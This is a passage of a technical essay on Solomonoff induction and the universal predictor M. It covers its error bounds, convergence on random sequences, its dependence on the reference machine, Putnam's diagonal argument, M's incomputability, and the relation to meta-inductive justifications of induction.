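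We can see how M uses its 20 bits by following two of its components. Suppose the fair coin has weight $2^{-5}$ and the 3/4 coin has weight $2^{-20}$. Each 1 multiplies the biased coin's weight relative to the fair coin's by 3/2, and each 0 multiplies it by 1/2. With three 1s for every 0, the biased coin gains an average of 0.189 bits a turn, which is the divergence between the two coins. It makes up its 15-bit deficit after about 80 turns.

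By itself, an expected number of 690 errors only ensures that the count stays below about 69,000 with probability 99 per cent. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) give a much tighter bound in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. They measure the error on each turn by the Hellinger distance, which adds up $(\sqrt{M}-\sqrt{\mu})^2$ over both symbols. Once M's lost probability has gone to the other symbol, this distance is at least as large as the squared error. They prove that the total distance exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2+s$ with probability at most $e^{-s/2}$, again leaving out the constant. For our coin, with $s=9.2$, the chance of more than about 2,300 errors above 0.1 is at most 1 per cent.

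Some observers only need to guess the next bit, not its probability. An observer who knows the 3/4 law always guesses 1 and is wrong a quarter of the time. An observer who guesses whichever bit M gives the higher probability does worse only on turns when that bit is 0. Each such turn adds at least 0.189 bits to M's total divergence, so there are at most about 106 of them on average. Each one raises the chance of a wrong guess from 1/4 to 3/4, so the observer using M makes at most about 53 extra mistakes on average. In a million turns, the observer who knows the law already makes about 250,000.

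*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version. If the law's probabilities always stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from 1/2, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most the total divergence divided by $\varepsilon$, which gives 55 here. If they can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, the general bound is much weaker, because it grows with the square root of the number of mistakes the informed observer makes. At nearly even odds, though, choosing the less likely outcome only slightly raises the chance of a mistake.

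### What happens in a single run

Solomonoff's bound limits the sum of M's squared errors, averaged over all the runs the box might produce. If that sum had any positive probability of being infinite, its average would be infinite too, which the bound rules out. So on the one run we see, the sum is finite with probability one. The terms of a finite sum must tend to zero, so M's predictions converge to the law's with probability one, for every computable law. In Sterkenburg's terms, M is reliable for all of these laws, though the bound again does not determine when the errors will occur.

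Convergence here means that the difference between the two probabilities shrinks, but their ratio need not tend to 1, which matters for rare events. Hutter and Muchnik consider a box that prints a 1 on turn $n$ with probability $1/(2n^3)$. With probability about 0.45 it never prints one. After $n-1$ zeros, M gives the next symbol a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$ of being a 1. Since $K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$, this is at least some constant times $1/n^2$. Both probabilities tend to zero, so their difference does too, but M's is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $n$. An insurer who used M would overprice this risk more and more. Péter Gács showed that, with probability one, the ratio does tend to 1 for the probabilities given to the symbol that actually comes.

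### Forecasts about the whole future

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that goes beyond predicting the next bit. It applies to any two measures $P$ and $Q$ such that every event with positive probability under $P$ also has positive probability under $Q$. Suppose a sequence is drawn from $P$ and both measures are updated after each symbol. With probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event tends to zero, even when we include events that depend on the whole infinite future. This is called strong merging. M satisfies the theorem's condition because it dominates every computable measure, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that M therefore merges strongly with each of them. If we count "the output stops here" as one more symbol, the theorem also covers M's lost probability, and the probability M gives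 to the output ever stopping tends to zero.

Strong merging requires much more than good predictions of the next bit. Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias also learns to predict the 3/4 coin, since its probability for a 1 tends to 3/4. But the coin's law makes it certain that the long-run share of 1s is exactly 3/4. Laplace's prior gives that event probability zero, as it does every exact bias, and the probability is still zero after a billion tosses. M has a component for this coin, so it gives the event a positive probability from the start, and that probability tends to 1.

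The thesis applies the theorem to a standard puzzle about induction. Suppose the symbols record whether each object is a raven and whether it is black, and the law never produces a raven of another color. Then M's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1, even though every record covers only finitely many ravens. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence, which can be slow, as in the earlier example of the box that prints only 1s.

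Merging happens because the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$ settles down as the record grows. If the bits follow $\mu$, the ratio's expected next value is never more than its present one. Since the ratio also can't be negative, by a standard theorem it converges to a finite limit with probability one. Dominance keeps that limit above zero. Once the ratio has settled, M and $\mu$ must give nearly the same probability to whatever the box prints next, since otherwise the ratio would move again.

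### What "with probability one" leaves out

Under a fair coin, each infinite sequence of flips has probability zero, so a theorem that holds with probability one can still fail on any particular sequence. The natural guess is that it fails only on sequences that look nothing like what the law would produce, such as endless heads.

Per Martin-Löf made this idea exact in 1966, and *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) restates his definition. A test for a computable measure $\mu$ is a program that lists, for each $k=1,2,3,\dots$, a set of strings. Under $\mu$, the probability that a sequence begins with a string from the $k$-th set must be at most $2^{-k}$. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a string from each set, and it is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ if it passes every test. For the fair coin, let the $k$-th set contain the strings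 of length $2k$ that have a 0 in every even place. Their total probability is $2^{-k}$, so this is a valid test, and any sequence with a 0 in every even place fails it. Sequences whose share of 1s doesn't tend to 1/2 fail other tests. Since there are only countably many tests, and a sequence drawn from $\mu$ fails each with probability zero, it is random with probability one.

Levin found an equivalent definition that uses M itself. A sequence is random for $\mu$ exactly when there is a constant $c$ such that

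$$M(x)\ \le\ c\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every beginning } x \text{ of the sequence.}$$

In other words, M never gets more than a fixed number of bits ahead of the law. If a sequence has a 0 in every even place, a component of M that predicts those 0s with certainty needs to encode only the other half of the bits, so M's lead over the fair coin grows by about half a bit per turn.

Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, found a gap in the proof that M predicts every random sequence correctly, and offered 128 euros for a solution. A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had stated this result as a theorem, and it is natural to expect if M can be used to define which sequences are random. The proof assumed that if the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$ stays bounded along a sequence, it must also converge. The ratio converges with probability one,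 but nobody had shown that it converges on every random sequence.

In 1987, Vladimir Vovk proved that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their predictions along it converge to each other. Every sequence is random for M by Levin's criterion, so Vovk's theorem would fill the gap if M were computable. But M is not computable, and Hutter argued that no proof from dominance alone could succeed.

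### A universal predictor that fails on a random sequence

In work first published in 2004, Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal predictor whose predictions fail to converge for at least one sequence that is random for the fair coin. Like M, this predictor dominates every semimeasure approximable from below.

The construction treats a sequence of bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The number $\alpha$ is, in effect, the smallest one for which M never assigns the first $n$ digits more than $2^{-n}$, their probability under a fair coin. By Levin's criterion, $\alpha$ is random. It is also approximable from below, because our estimates of $\alpha$ never fall as our estimates of M rise.

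Now let $\nu$ spread probability evenly over the numbers below $\alpha$ and give none to the numbers above it. Suppose $\alpha$ begins 0.101 and the record so far is a single 1. Every number that begins 0.11 is larger than $\alpha$, so $\nu$ assigns probability 1 to the next digit being 0, which is correct. The same thing happens before every 0 in $\alpha$, although the fair coin always gives 0 a probability of 1/2.

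Since $\nu$ is approximable from below, we may mix it with M:

$$M'(x)=\tfrac{8}{9}\,\nu(x)+\tfrac{1}{9}\,M(x).$$

$M'$ gives every record at least a ninth of the probability $M$ gives it. It is therefore universal too, its regret bounds are at most 3.2 bits worse, and Solomonoff's theorem applies to it. But wherever $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1, $M'$ gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3. In a sequence that is random for the fair coin, this happens at about a quarter of all positions, so the errors do not converge to zero.

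Because $\alpha$ is random and $M'$ is universal, $M'(x)$ stays within constant factors of $2^{-n}$ along $\alpha$, so the total log loss of $M'$ stays within a fixed number of bits of the fair coin's. Extra loss on other digits roughly offsets any reduction on those 0s. This is an example of Sterkenburg's point that bounded regret doesn't force predictions to converge on every sequence.

Solomonoff's theorem still holds, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing $\alpha$, and a box built to print $\alpha$ would not be following the fair coin's law. But the attempt to replace "with probability one" with a description of the sequences on which M succeeds has failed. Martin-Löf randomness is not necessary for success either, since Hutter and Muchnik also show that every universal semimeasure converges to some computable laws along sequences that are not random for those laws.

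The result depends on which universal semimeasure is used as the predictor. Hutter and Muchnik's proof of failure covers only specially built ones, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists as open whether some other one converges on every random sequence. Milovanov reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to a wide class of universal semimeasures in 2013.

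### Predicting with the best explanation

A predictor can converge on every random sequence if it doesn't have to be universal. Hutter and Muchnik build a mixture W whose components are either computable measures or functions that give probability zero to all records beyond some length. Each function of the second kind stops contributing once the record passes its length, and W has no component like $\nu$ that could spoil its predictions. W is still approximable from below, but it doesn't dominate everything that M does, and they could not establish how fast it converges on individual sequences.

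Milovanov's predictor doesn't average at all. For each record $x$, it picks the computable measure $Q$ that minimizes

$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$$

and predicts with that measure alone. We can read the score as $K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$, the number of bits needed to describe first the law and then the record with its help, plus a further penalty of $2K(Q)$ for complicated laws. With the two coins from before, the 3/4 coin now starts 45 bits behind the fair coin instead of 15, so it takes about 240 turns to overtake, three times as long as in the mixture.

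Suppose the sequence is random for the true law $P$. Then the score of $P$ never exceeds $-\log_2 M(x)$ by more than a fixed amount. By dominance, the score of any other law $Q$ is at least $-\log_2 M(x)+2K(Q)$, up to a constant, so laws above a certain complexity are never chosen, and only finitely many candidates are left. The score of any candidate for which the sequence isn't random exceeds that of $P$ by more and more bits, so after some point no such candidate is chosen. The sequence is random for the remaining candidates, so by Vovk's theorem their predictions converge to those of $P$.

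The extra penalty keeps the list of candidates finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that if we minimize $K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$ alone, the chosen law may keep changing forever.

Milovanov's predictor also has a finite sum of expected squared errors for every computable law, but the bound he can prove is far worse than Solomonoff's. It is proportional to $K(P)\,2^{1.5K(P)}$, which for $K(P)=20$ is about 21 billion times a constant, compared with 6.9 for M. The exponential factor arises because he counts every law that might at some point be the best explanation and adds a separate bound on the errors made under each. He knows of no sequence on which that many laws become the best explanation at some point, so the actual sum may be much smaller.

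## A box that has produced only a short record

The bounds on M's errors all include a complexity term, such as the 20 or 50 bits in the earlier examples. That term is small compared with a million turns, but random guessing loses only 10 bits over the first ten turns, so the bounds guarantee nothing for a record that short. M still gives a definite probability for the next bit, but that probability depends heavily on the reference machine.

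### Two machines and ten zeros

Suppose the box has printed ten 0s. Let $U$ be a universal machine on which "print 0s forever" is a short program. We can use $U$ to build a second machine, $V$, that starts by reading one input bit. If the bit is 0, $V$ prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If it is 1, $V$ runs $U$ on the rest of the input. $V$ is also universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for $U$ gives a program for $V$ with the same output.

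Half of all random inputs to $V$ begin with a 0, so

$$M_V(x)=\tfrac12\,o(x)+\tfrac12\,M_U(x),$$

where $o(x)$ is 1 if $x$ agrees with the odd sequence 00000000001111… and 0 otherwise. To get figures, suppose that $M_U$ gives ten 0s a probability of 1/32, eleven 0s a probability of 30/1024, and ten 0s followed by a 1 a probability of 1/1024.

| | $M_U$ | $M_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
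| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Total loss on ten 0s | 5.00 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Total loss on eleven 0s | 5.09 bits | 6.09 bits |

We can make the disagreement as extreme as we like. If the machine prints the odd sequence unless its first twenty input bits are all 1s, the probability of an eleventh 0 falls to about one in 36 million. If another machine prints the all-zeros sequence under the same condition, the probability of a 1 is less than one in a billion. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove more generally that we can mix any component into a universal mixture, at almost any weight, and the result is still universal.

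If the eleventh bit is a 0, the odd sequence drops out. From then on $M_V$ is exactly half of $M_U$ on every possible record. The factor of one half cancels when we condition, so the two predictors agree forever. But the number ten was arbitrary. After a thousand 0s, or a million, we could build another machine that gives extra weight to a sequence changing at the next bit, so no fixed record length is enough to correct every machine.

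### The invariance theorem

The standard defense starts from the fact that universal machines can imitate each other. Call a string $t$ a translator from $V$ to $U$ if $U$, given $t$ followed by any input, does what $V$ would do with that input alone. Write $K_U(V)$ for the length of the shortest translator. The invariance theorem is that, for every string $s$,

$$K_U(s)\ \le\ K_U(V)+K_V(s).$$

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* proves this in one step. Let $p$ be the shortest program for $s$ on $V$. Then $t$ followed by $p$ is a program that makes $U$ print $s$, and its length is the right-hand side of the inequality. Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

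The version for M follows from dominance. Since $U$ can imitate $V$, $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-K_U(V)}M_V(x)$ for every record $x$, so the total loss of $M_U$ exceeds that of $M_V$ by at most $K_U(V)$ bits. In the example, a single 1 translates from $U$ to $V$, which is why the total loss of $M_V$ was exactly one bit higher than that of $M_U$. The translator from $V$ to $U$ has to describe the odd sequence, which might take 40 bits.

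It can take far more data to outweigh the choice of machine. Müller considers a string of a million coin tosses and a machine altered to print it in response to a one-bit command. The string's probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on the altered one. The invariance theorem still holds for these two machines, with a constant of about a million bits.

If we fix two machines and then let the record grow, the theorem's constant stays the same, and the difference in loss per symbol shrinks to zero. If the box follows a computable law, both predictors also converge to that law with probability one, and therefore to each other. Sterkenburg notes that on some other sequences, two versions of M never come to agree. But if we fix the string first, we can find a universal machine on which it has a one-bit program. The complexity of ten particular bits therefore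 depends on the machine as well as the bits, and the theorem gives no way to remove that dependence.

If a bad choice of machine favors the wrong sequence, an observer who only predicts will eventually see that sequence fail. Leike and Hutter show that an agent who also acts may never see such evidence. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In their example, the prior gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The agent therefore has no reason to depart, so it never collects evidence against this environment, which keeps its weight. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correct guess, this can keep the agent on a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly, which is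 worse than tossing a coin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that adding deliberate exploration can alleviate the problem.

### Looking for a natural machine

$V$ seems rigged. If someone could say precisely what is wrong with it, we might be able to rule out such machines and be left with a single M, or at least a family that roughly agrees.

Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He feeds random bits to a universal machine one at a time. After each bit, the machine's response to further input defines a new machine, so the bits trace a random walk from machine to machine. He restricts the walk to universal machines. From $V$, the walk goes straight to $U$, because a 0 would leave a machine that can only print the odd sequence and is no longer universal. To get from $U$ to $V$, the random bits have to form a whole translator by chance. If the walk spent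 a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights for the machines, and unnatural machines such as $V$ might get small weights.

Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, turns into $U$ if they are all 0s, and otherwise turns into $M_{i+1}$. Starting from $M_1$, the walk stays on the chain forever with probability

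$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-2^{-i}\bigr)\approx 0.289.$$

Fixed shares would require the walk to return to $M_1$ with probability one. Some restricted sets of machines do have fixed shares, such as a set in which every machine resets to a chosen $U$ whenever a chosen word appears in the input. But then the shares depend on the word and on $U$.

Müller also has a more general argument, which seems to me more damaging to the whole search. We can rename the outputs of every universal machine by the same reversible computable rule, such as flipping each bit after the tenth. The renamed machines are still universal, and the translators between them have the same lengths as before. On the renamed $U$, ten 0s followed by endless 1s has exactly the programs that endless 0s had on the original. So we can't use how easily machines imitate each other to decide which of the two sequences is the simple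 one. Müller argues that this ambiguity will defeat any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and "green" is simpler than "grue" only in a language whose basic terms are "green" and "blue". If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, $V$ predicts that the emeralds are grue.

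Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful" and consider another proposal, which is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. They point out that we then have to choose the reference machine. The test also isn't very strict, since $V$ passes it with translators of 1 bit and perhaps 40 bits.

Averaging over all universal machines still requires a choice, because the average needs weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that the result is always the M of some single universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

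### Neth's dilemma

Without a natural choice of machine, defenders of M can still reply that different machines' predictions differ at first but converge as the record grows. Critics also object that nobody can compute M, and defenders reply that we can compute approximations to it. Neth grants each reply for the sake of argument, but says we can't use both.

Two versions of M converge because each dominates the other, so neither rules out anything the other allows. Computable approximations lose this property. Hilary Putnam's argument, which involves a box built to defeat its predictor, shows that every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed ever to agree.

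Two predictors can see the same evidence and disagree more with each new bit. Suppose one gives equal weight to "only 1s" and a fair coin, while the other gives equal weight to "1010…" and a fair coin. The box prints only 1s. After twenty of them, the first predictor is almost certain that the 1s will go on forever. For the second predictor, the second bit rules out "1010…" and leaves only the fair coin, so it gives every later 1 a probability of 1/2 and endless 1s a probability of zero. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalises this. If one measure gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

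We could restore agreement by accepting only approximations that rule out the same events, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and M was meant to assume nothing beyond computability. Neth concludes that a defender has to choose between M and an approximation. With M, the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, but nobody can compute the predictions. An approximation can be computed, but its predictions may depend on the choice of machine forever.

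A defender might answer that M is still the real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it, so it doesn't matter whether they converge. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner could hold an incomputable prior, since it can represent and act on only computable ones.

A more modest defense, which Solomonoff gave in 1997, is that algorithmic probability can serve as a "gold standard" for induction despite being incomputable. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, the study of standards that real reasoners can approach but not meet. As we allow the approximation more steps and longer programs, it converges to M, so in one clear sense raising these bounds does bring us closer to the standard.

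Sterkenburg still thinks the standard gives almost no guidance. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine on which a limited search will find only that predictor, which then counts as an approximation to M like any other. M was held up as the ideal because it learns every computable law, but this is equally true of $M_U$ and $M_V$, so it gives no reason to approximate one rather than the other. No computable approximation learns every computable law. In his view, all that remains is advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it would be more useful to ask what assumptions a method makes and where they are appropriate.

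I think the ideal has more content than that for someone who has already chosen a machine $U$, because $M_U$ then gives a definite answer after ten bits and we can ask how close a method comes to it. But I am conceding Sterkenburg's main point, since the reasons for choosing $U$ have to come from somewhere else.

### What Occam's razor contributes

Many people value Solomonoff induction mainly as a justification for preferring simple explanations. M gives short programs more weight, so records with short programs get high probability, and M favors whichever next bit keeps the record compressible. Compressibility here is a very broad notion, because if any machine can compress a long record, $U$ can compress it almost as well by adding a translator. The resulting predictor succeeds on every computable source, which looks like evidence that favoring simplicity works.

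Sterkenburg objects that the proofs of success rely only on dominance, not on simplicity. A mixture has dominance with any positive weights, though changing the weights changes the constants in the bounds.

His representation theorem, which extends work by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, takes the point further. Usually the reference machine's random input comes from a fair coin, and that is the only reason a program of length $\ell$ has probability $2^{-\ell}$. Suppose that we use a coin that shows 1 three quarters of the time. A program consisting of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.056 and one consisting of ten 0s about one in a million, though their lengths are equal. The predictor for any one machine will usually change. But as we go through all the universal machines, we get exactly the same collection of predictors as with the fair coin. In symbols,

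$$\{\mu_U\}_U=\{\xi_w\}_w .$$

The left side, $\mu_U$, is the output distribution of a universal machine $U$ whose input follows $\mu$. Here $\mu$ can be any computable measure that gives each infinite sequence probability zero and gives positive probability to the codes $U$ uses for other machines. The right side, $\xi_w$, is a mixture of all semimeasures approximable from below, with computable positive weights $w$. These weights need not be defined in terms of programs. For example, we could list the semimeasures and give the $i$-th one the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, and by the theorem some universal machine with fair-coin input yields exactly that mixture.

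So every version of M has a description in which short programs get more weight, and others in which programs get no extra weight for being short. Sterkenburg takes this to show that the razor doesn't help explain why M predicts well. An advocate could reply that the fair-coin description is the natural one, but they would need an argument for that as well as an argument for a natural machine, which is still missing.

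His objection is convincing for long records, where any positive weight on the true law is eventually enough. On a short record the weights matter a great deal, and part of the razor still holds. By Soares's argument, there are so many long programs that nearly all of them must get very little weight. This limits how many hypotheses can start out likely, but not which ones. $V$ satisfies the limit even though it gives half its weight to ten 0s followed by endless 1s.

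## A box built to defeat its predictor

Nobody can run M, so anyone who needs a forecast has to use a computable predictor, a rule $p$ that some program can carry out. We can use any such rule to build a box on which that rule does no better than guessing.

### Putnam's argument

The box contains a copy of $p$. On every turn, the copy reads the record so far and calculates the probability of a 1. If that probability is above 1/2, the box emits a 0. Otherwise it emits a 1. An observer who also predicts with $p$ therefore assigns probability at most 1/2 to the bit that appears, and incurs a log loss of at least one bit on every turn.

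Laplace's rule is a good first example of a predictor the box can defeat. After $s$ 1s in $n$ turns, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. This probability starts at 1/2, and the box emits a 1. It rises to 2/3, and the box emits a 0. It returns to 1/2, and the box emits a 1. It rises to 3/5, and the box emits a 0. The output is 1010…, the record on which Laplace's rule lost about 1004.7 bits in a thousand turns.

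Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, which Sterkenburg summarizes. The box runs $p$ and outputs a bit to which $p$ assigns a probability of at most 1/2. If $p$ is computable, then so is the box's output, but $p$ never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Therefore, no computable predictor converges to the right answers on every computable sequence.

If a program can calculate $p$'s probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, it can't always determine whether one of them is exactly 1/2. The box can instead calculate the probability on turn $t$ to within $2^{-t-2}$ and choose its bit from that estimate. It will sometimes emit a bit to which $p$ gave a probability very slightly above 1/2, but this reduces $p$'s total log loss over the endless record by less than one bit.

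We could repair $p$ by mixing it half and half with the sequence that defeated it. The new predictor loses at most one bit in total on the old box, but it is also computable, so another box defeats it. The same happens if a program lists infinitely many predictors and we mix them all with computable weights. The mixture is computable, so some box makes it lose about one bit a turn. By the regret bound, no predictor on the list can beat the mixture on that box by more than a fixed number of bits, so the same box defeats them all. Therefore no program can list all the computable measures, which was one reason Levin turned to a wider class.

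Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs the two conditions that Putnam set for such a rule. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the rule should eventually give the pattern's next instance a probability above 1/2 and keep it there. Second, at any point, we should be able to calculate how many more confirming instances would raise the next one's probability above 1/2. The second condition is weaker than requiring a computable predictor, but a slightly different box still defeats the rule. It outputs the calculated number of 1s, then outputs a 0 just when the rule gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, and starts again.

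Putnam's example of a computable pattern was a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so a faithful reconstruction of those methods should be able to too. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider one. He would admit only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. That restriction is an assumption about the box, and Laplace's rule fails even under it, because the rule can't learn 1010…, where each symbol depends only on the one before.

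Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the first one that still fits the data, and this method will learn any computable pattern that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg finds no advantage in this method. If a computable procedure decides which hypotheses come up and when, the whole method is a computable predictor, so some box defeats it. If the procedure isn't computable, the method fails Putnam's second condition, just as a Bayesian method would.

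A richer language makes the conflict worse. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies rules that assign a probability to every sentence of a language containing arithmetic, as a language for science presumably must. If such a rule gives probability one to all arithmetical truths and zero to all arithmetical falsehoods, no formula of arithmetic can define it, so no program can compute it. A formula that defined the rule would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The paper then weakens the requirement to giving probability one to whatever the axioms prove. Some rules that meet this weaker requirement are definable in arithmetic, but none is computable.

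### M on the same box

M has no trouble with the box built against $p$. That box runs a program made up of a program for $p$ and a fixed routine that consults it and picks the bit. M's total loss on a deterministic box is never more than the length of the box's program, so here it is at most

$$K(p)+c,$$

where $c$ covers the routine and does not depend on $p$. Suppose $p$ takes 300 bits to describe and the routine 50. After a million turns the observer who uses $p$ has lost about a million bits, and M has lost at most 350.

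The power of $p$ makes little difference. For example, $p$ could run every program of up to a thousand bits for an astronomical number of steps in an attempt to approximate M. The instructions for doing this are short, so the box that defeats $p$ also has a short program, and M learns it quickly.

Could we put M in the box? Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this question to prove that M is not computable. Suppose that it were. Then the box containing M would run some program, and M would give its output $z_1z_2z_3\dots$ at least a fixed positive probability $w$, however long the record grew. But the box always emits a bit to which M gives at most 1/2, so

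$$2^{-t}\ \ge\ M(z_1\dots z_t)\ \ge\ w\ >\ 0$$

for every $t$, which is impossible. M can succeed on every computable box only because no program can calculate M and turn it into one of them.

### Why the predictions only settle in the limit

M's incomputability would matter less if a program could approximate its predictions from below, as it can the probabilities of whole records. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can. Sterkenburg gave a shorter proof by constructing another box.

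Suppose that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. The box begins by computing lower bounds on the probability that M assigns to another 1 after a run of 1s. It does this for runs of every length, improving the bounds in rotation so that no single calculation holds up the others. An endless run of 1s is computable, so M's probability for the next 1 tends to one as the run grows. So the box eventually finds a length $t_0$ at which the lower bound exceeds 1/2, which means M's true probability does too. It then emits $t_0$ 1s followed by a 0.

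Next it considers records that begin with those symbols and go on with 1s. "These symbols, then 1s for ever" is also computable, so the search succeeds again, at some length $t_1$, and the box emits $t_1$ more 1s and another 0. It carries on like this for ever and prints

$$1^{t_0}\,0\,1^{t_1}\,0\,1^{t_2}\,0\dots$$

Every step is a finite calculation, so the sequence is computable, and M's total loss on it must be finite. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and M gave each one a probability below 1/2, so its total loss is infinite. The program we assumed therefore cannot exist.

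The proof requires estimates that approach their limits from below. If the estimates only had to converge, one could rise above 1/2 and later fall back, and the box would have emitted its 0 at the wrong moment. M's predictions are limit-computable, so they have estimates of this weaker kind.

Normalised M, whose predictions add up to one, is no easier to calculate. Its predictions are limit-computable, but the probabilities of whole records are now only limit-computable too. Leike and Hutter show that if we throw out the programs that eventually stop printing, the resulting predictor is not even limit-computable on some reference machines. To know whether a program counts, we would have to know that it prints bits forever, and no finite stretch of its behavior establishes that.

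### A forecast that is due today

Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable quantity as one with an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any time to take its current answer. A weather forecaster can't wait for the limit, so they would have to use the current answer without knowing how close it is.

So the forecaster needs a rule for when to stop. One rule is to run the approximation for $2^t$ steps on turn $t$. A more cautious rule is to wait until the estimate hasn't moved by more than 0.01 for a billion steps. Both rules are computable, and Sterkenburg points out that an approximation with a computable stopping rule is a computable predictor. It therefore no longer learns every computable sequence, and we can build the box on which it loses a bit a turn. M itself would lose perhaps a few hundred bits in total on that box. If the decisions to stop follow no computable rule, then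 it is misleading to say that approximation lets anyone use M.

M gives a particular 350-bit program an initial probability of about $2^{-350}$, so a forecaster who trusts M's weights will hardly expect to meet that box. The argument rules out a guarantee that covers all computable boxes, but it doesn't show that a given approximation will do badly on the boxes people come across. Still, a forecaster who hopes to do well on those boxes is relying on a further assumption about them, which universality was supposed to make unnecessary.

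### The construction turned on M

No program can compute M, but a box with a halting oracle could. For example, to find out whether $M(x)$ exceeds 1/8, the box takes a program that keeps improving a lower estimate of $M(x)$ and halts once the estimate passes 1/8, then uses the oracle to determine whether that program halts. Repeating this with other thresholds gives $M(x)$ to any accuracy, and hence M's predictions.

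A box can defeat M by estimating M's probabilities for 0 and 1 to within 0.1 on every turn and emitting the bit with the lower estimate. M's two probabilities add up to at most one, so the true probability of the emitted bit is at most 0.6. M's log loss is therefore at least 0.737 bits per turn, or 737,000 bits over a million turns. This does not contradict the theorems about M, because neither the box's output nor any probability law that makes that output certain is computable.

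M's failure on such a box looks exactly like its correct response to a fair coin. Suppose the box improves its estimates, as in the earlier construction, so that the probability M gives each emitted bit exceeds 1/2 by less and less. Then $M(x)$ is at most $2\times2^{-n}$, where $x$ is the first $n$ bits of output. By Levin's criterion, the output is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, so it passes every computable test of randomness.

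M's predictions also approach 1/2. In the mailing-list discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) explains why this happens for a box that always emits the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. Each new bit cuts M's probability for the record at least in half. Only a limited number of bits can cut it by much more than half, because M always gives a record of $n$ bits at least some fixed fraction of $2^{-n}$. The same reasoning works for the box with improving estimates. An observer who had the oracle and knew how the box worked would predict every bit.

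M's loss exceeds that of each computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the predictor. So if M loses about $n$ bits in $n$ turns here, every computable predictor loses at least about $n$ bits minus a constant.

### As good as any method that can be run?

That last fact supports the defence of M that where it fails, every predictor we could run fails too. This defence is modelled on Reichenbach's vindication of induction. He recommended expecting the observed frequency to continue, because this rule will find the limit of the frequencies if they have one.

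*In Search for Optimal Methods* points out that Reichenbach's argument fails because we can't rule out in advance that another method, such as clairvoyance, might do better. Ordinary methods can too. On the sequence 1010…, Reichenbach's rule finds the limiting frequency of 1/2, which doesn't help predict the next bit, while anyone who has noticed the alternation can predict every bit that follows.

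The philosopher Gerhard Schurz deals with this by applying induction to prediction methods. His meta-inductivist looks at the track records of all the available methods and bases each forecast on theirs. The simplest version imitates whichever method has done best so far, so if one of the methods is a successful clairvoyant, the meta-inductivist will end up following it. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) describes a two-step justification of induction. First, meta-induction can be proved mathematically to be optimal, whatever the world is like. Second, ordinary induction has had the better track record so far, which gives the meta-inductivist a reason to keep using it.

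Bayesian mixtures can also be used for meta-induction, since their weights shift towards the methods that have predicted well. M seems to be the most ambitious form of meta-induction possible, because its guarantee covers a pool containing every computable predictor. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2019) raises a difficulty for Schurz, whose argument needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new methods join the pool. M might help with this, since no new computable method can join a pool that already contains them all.

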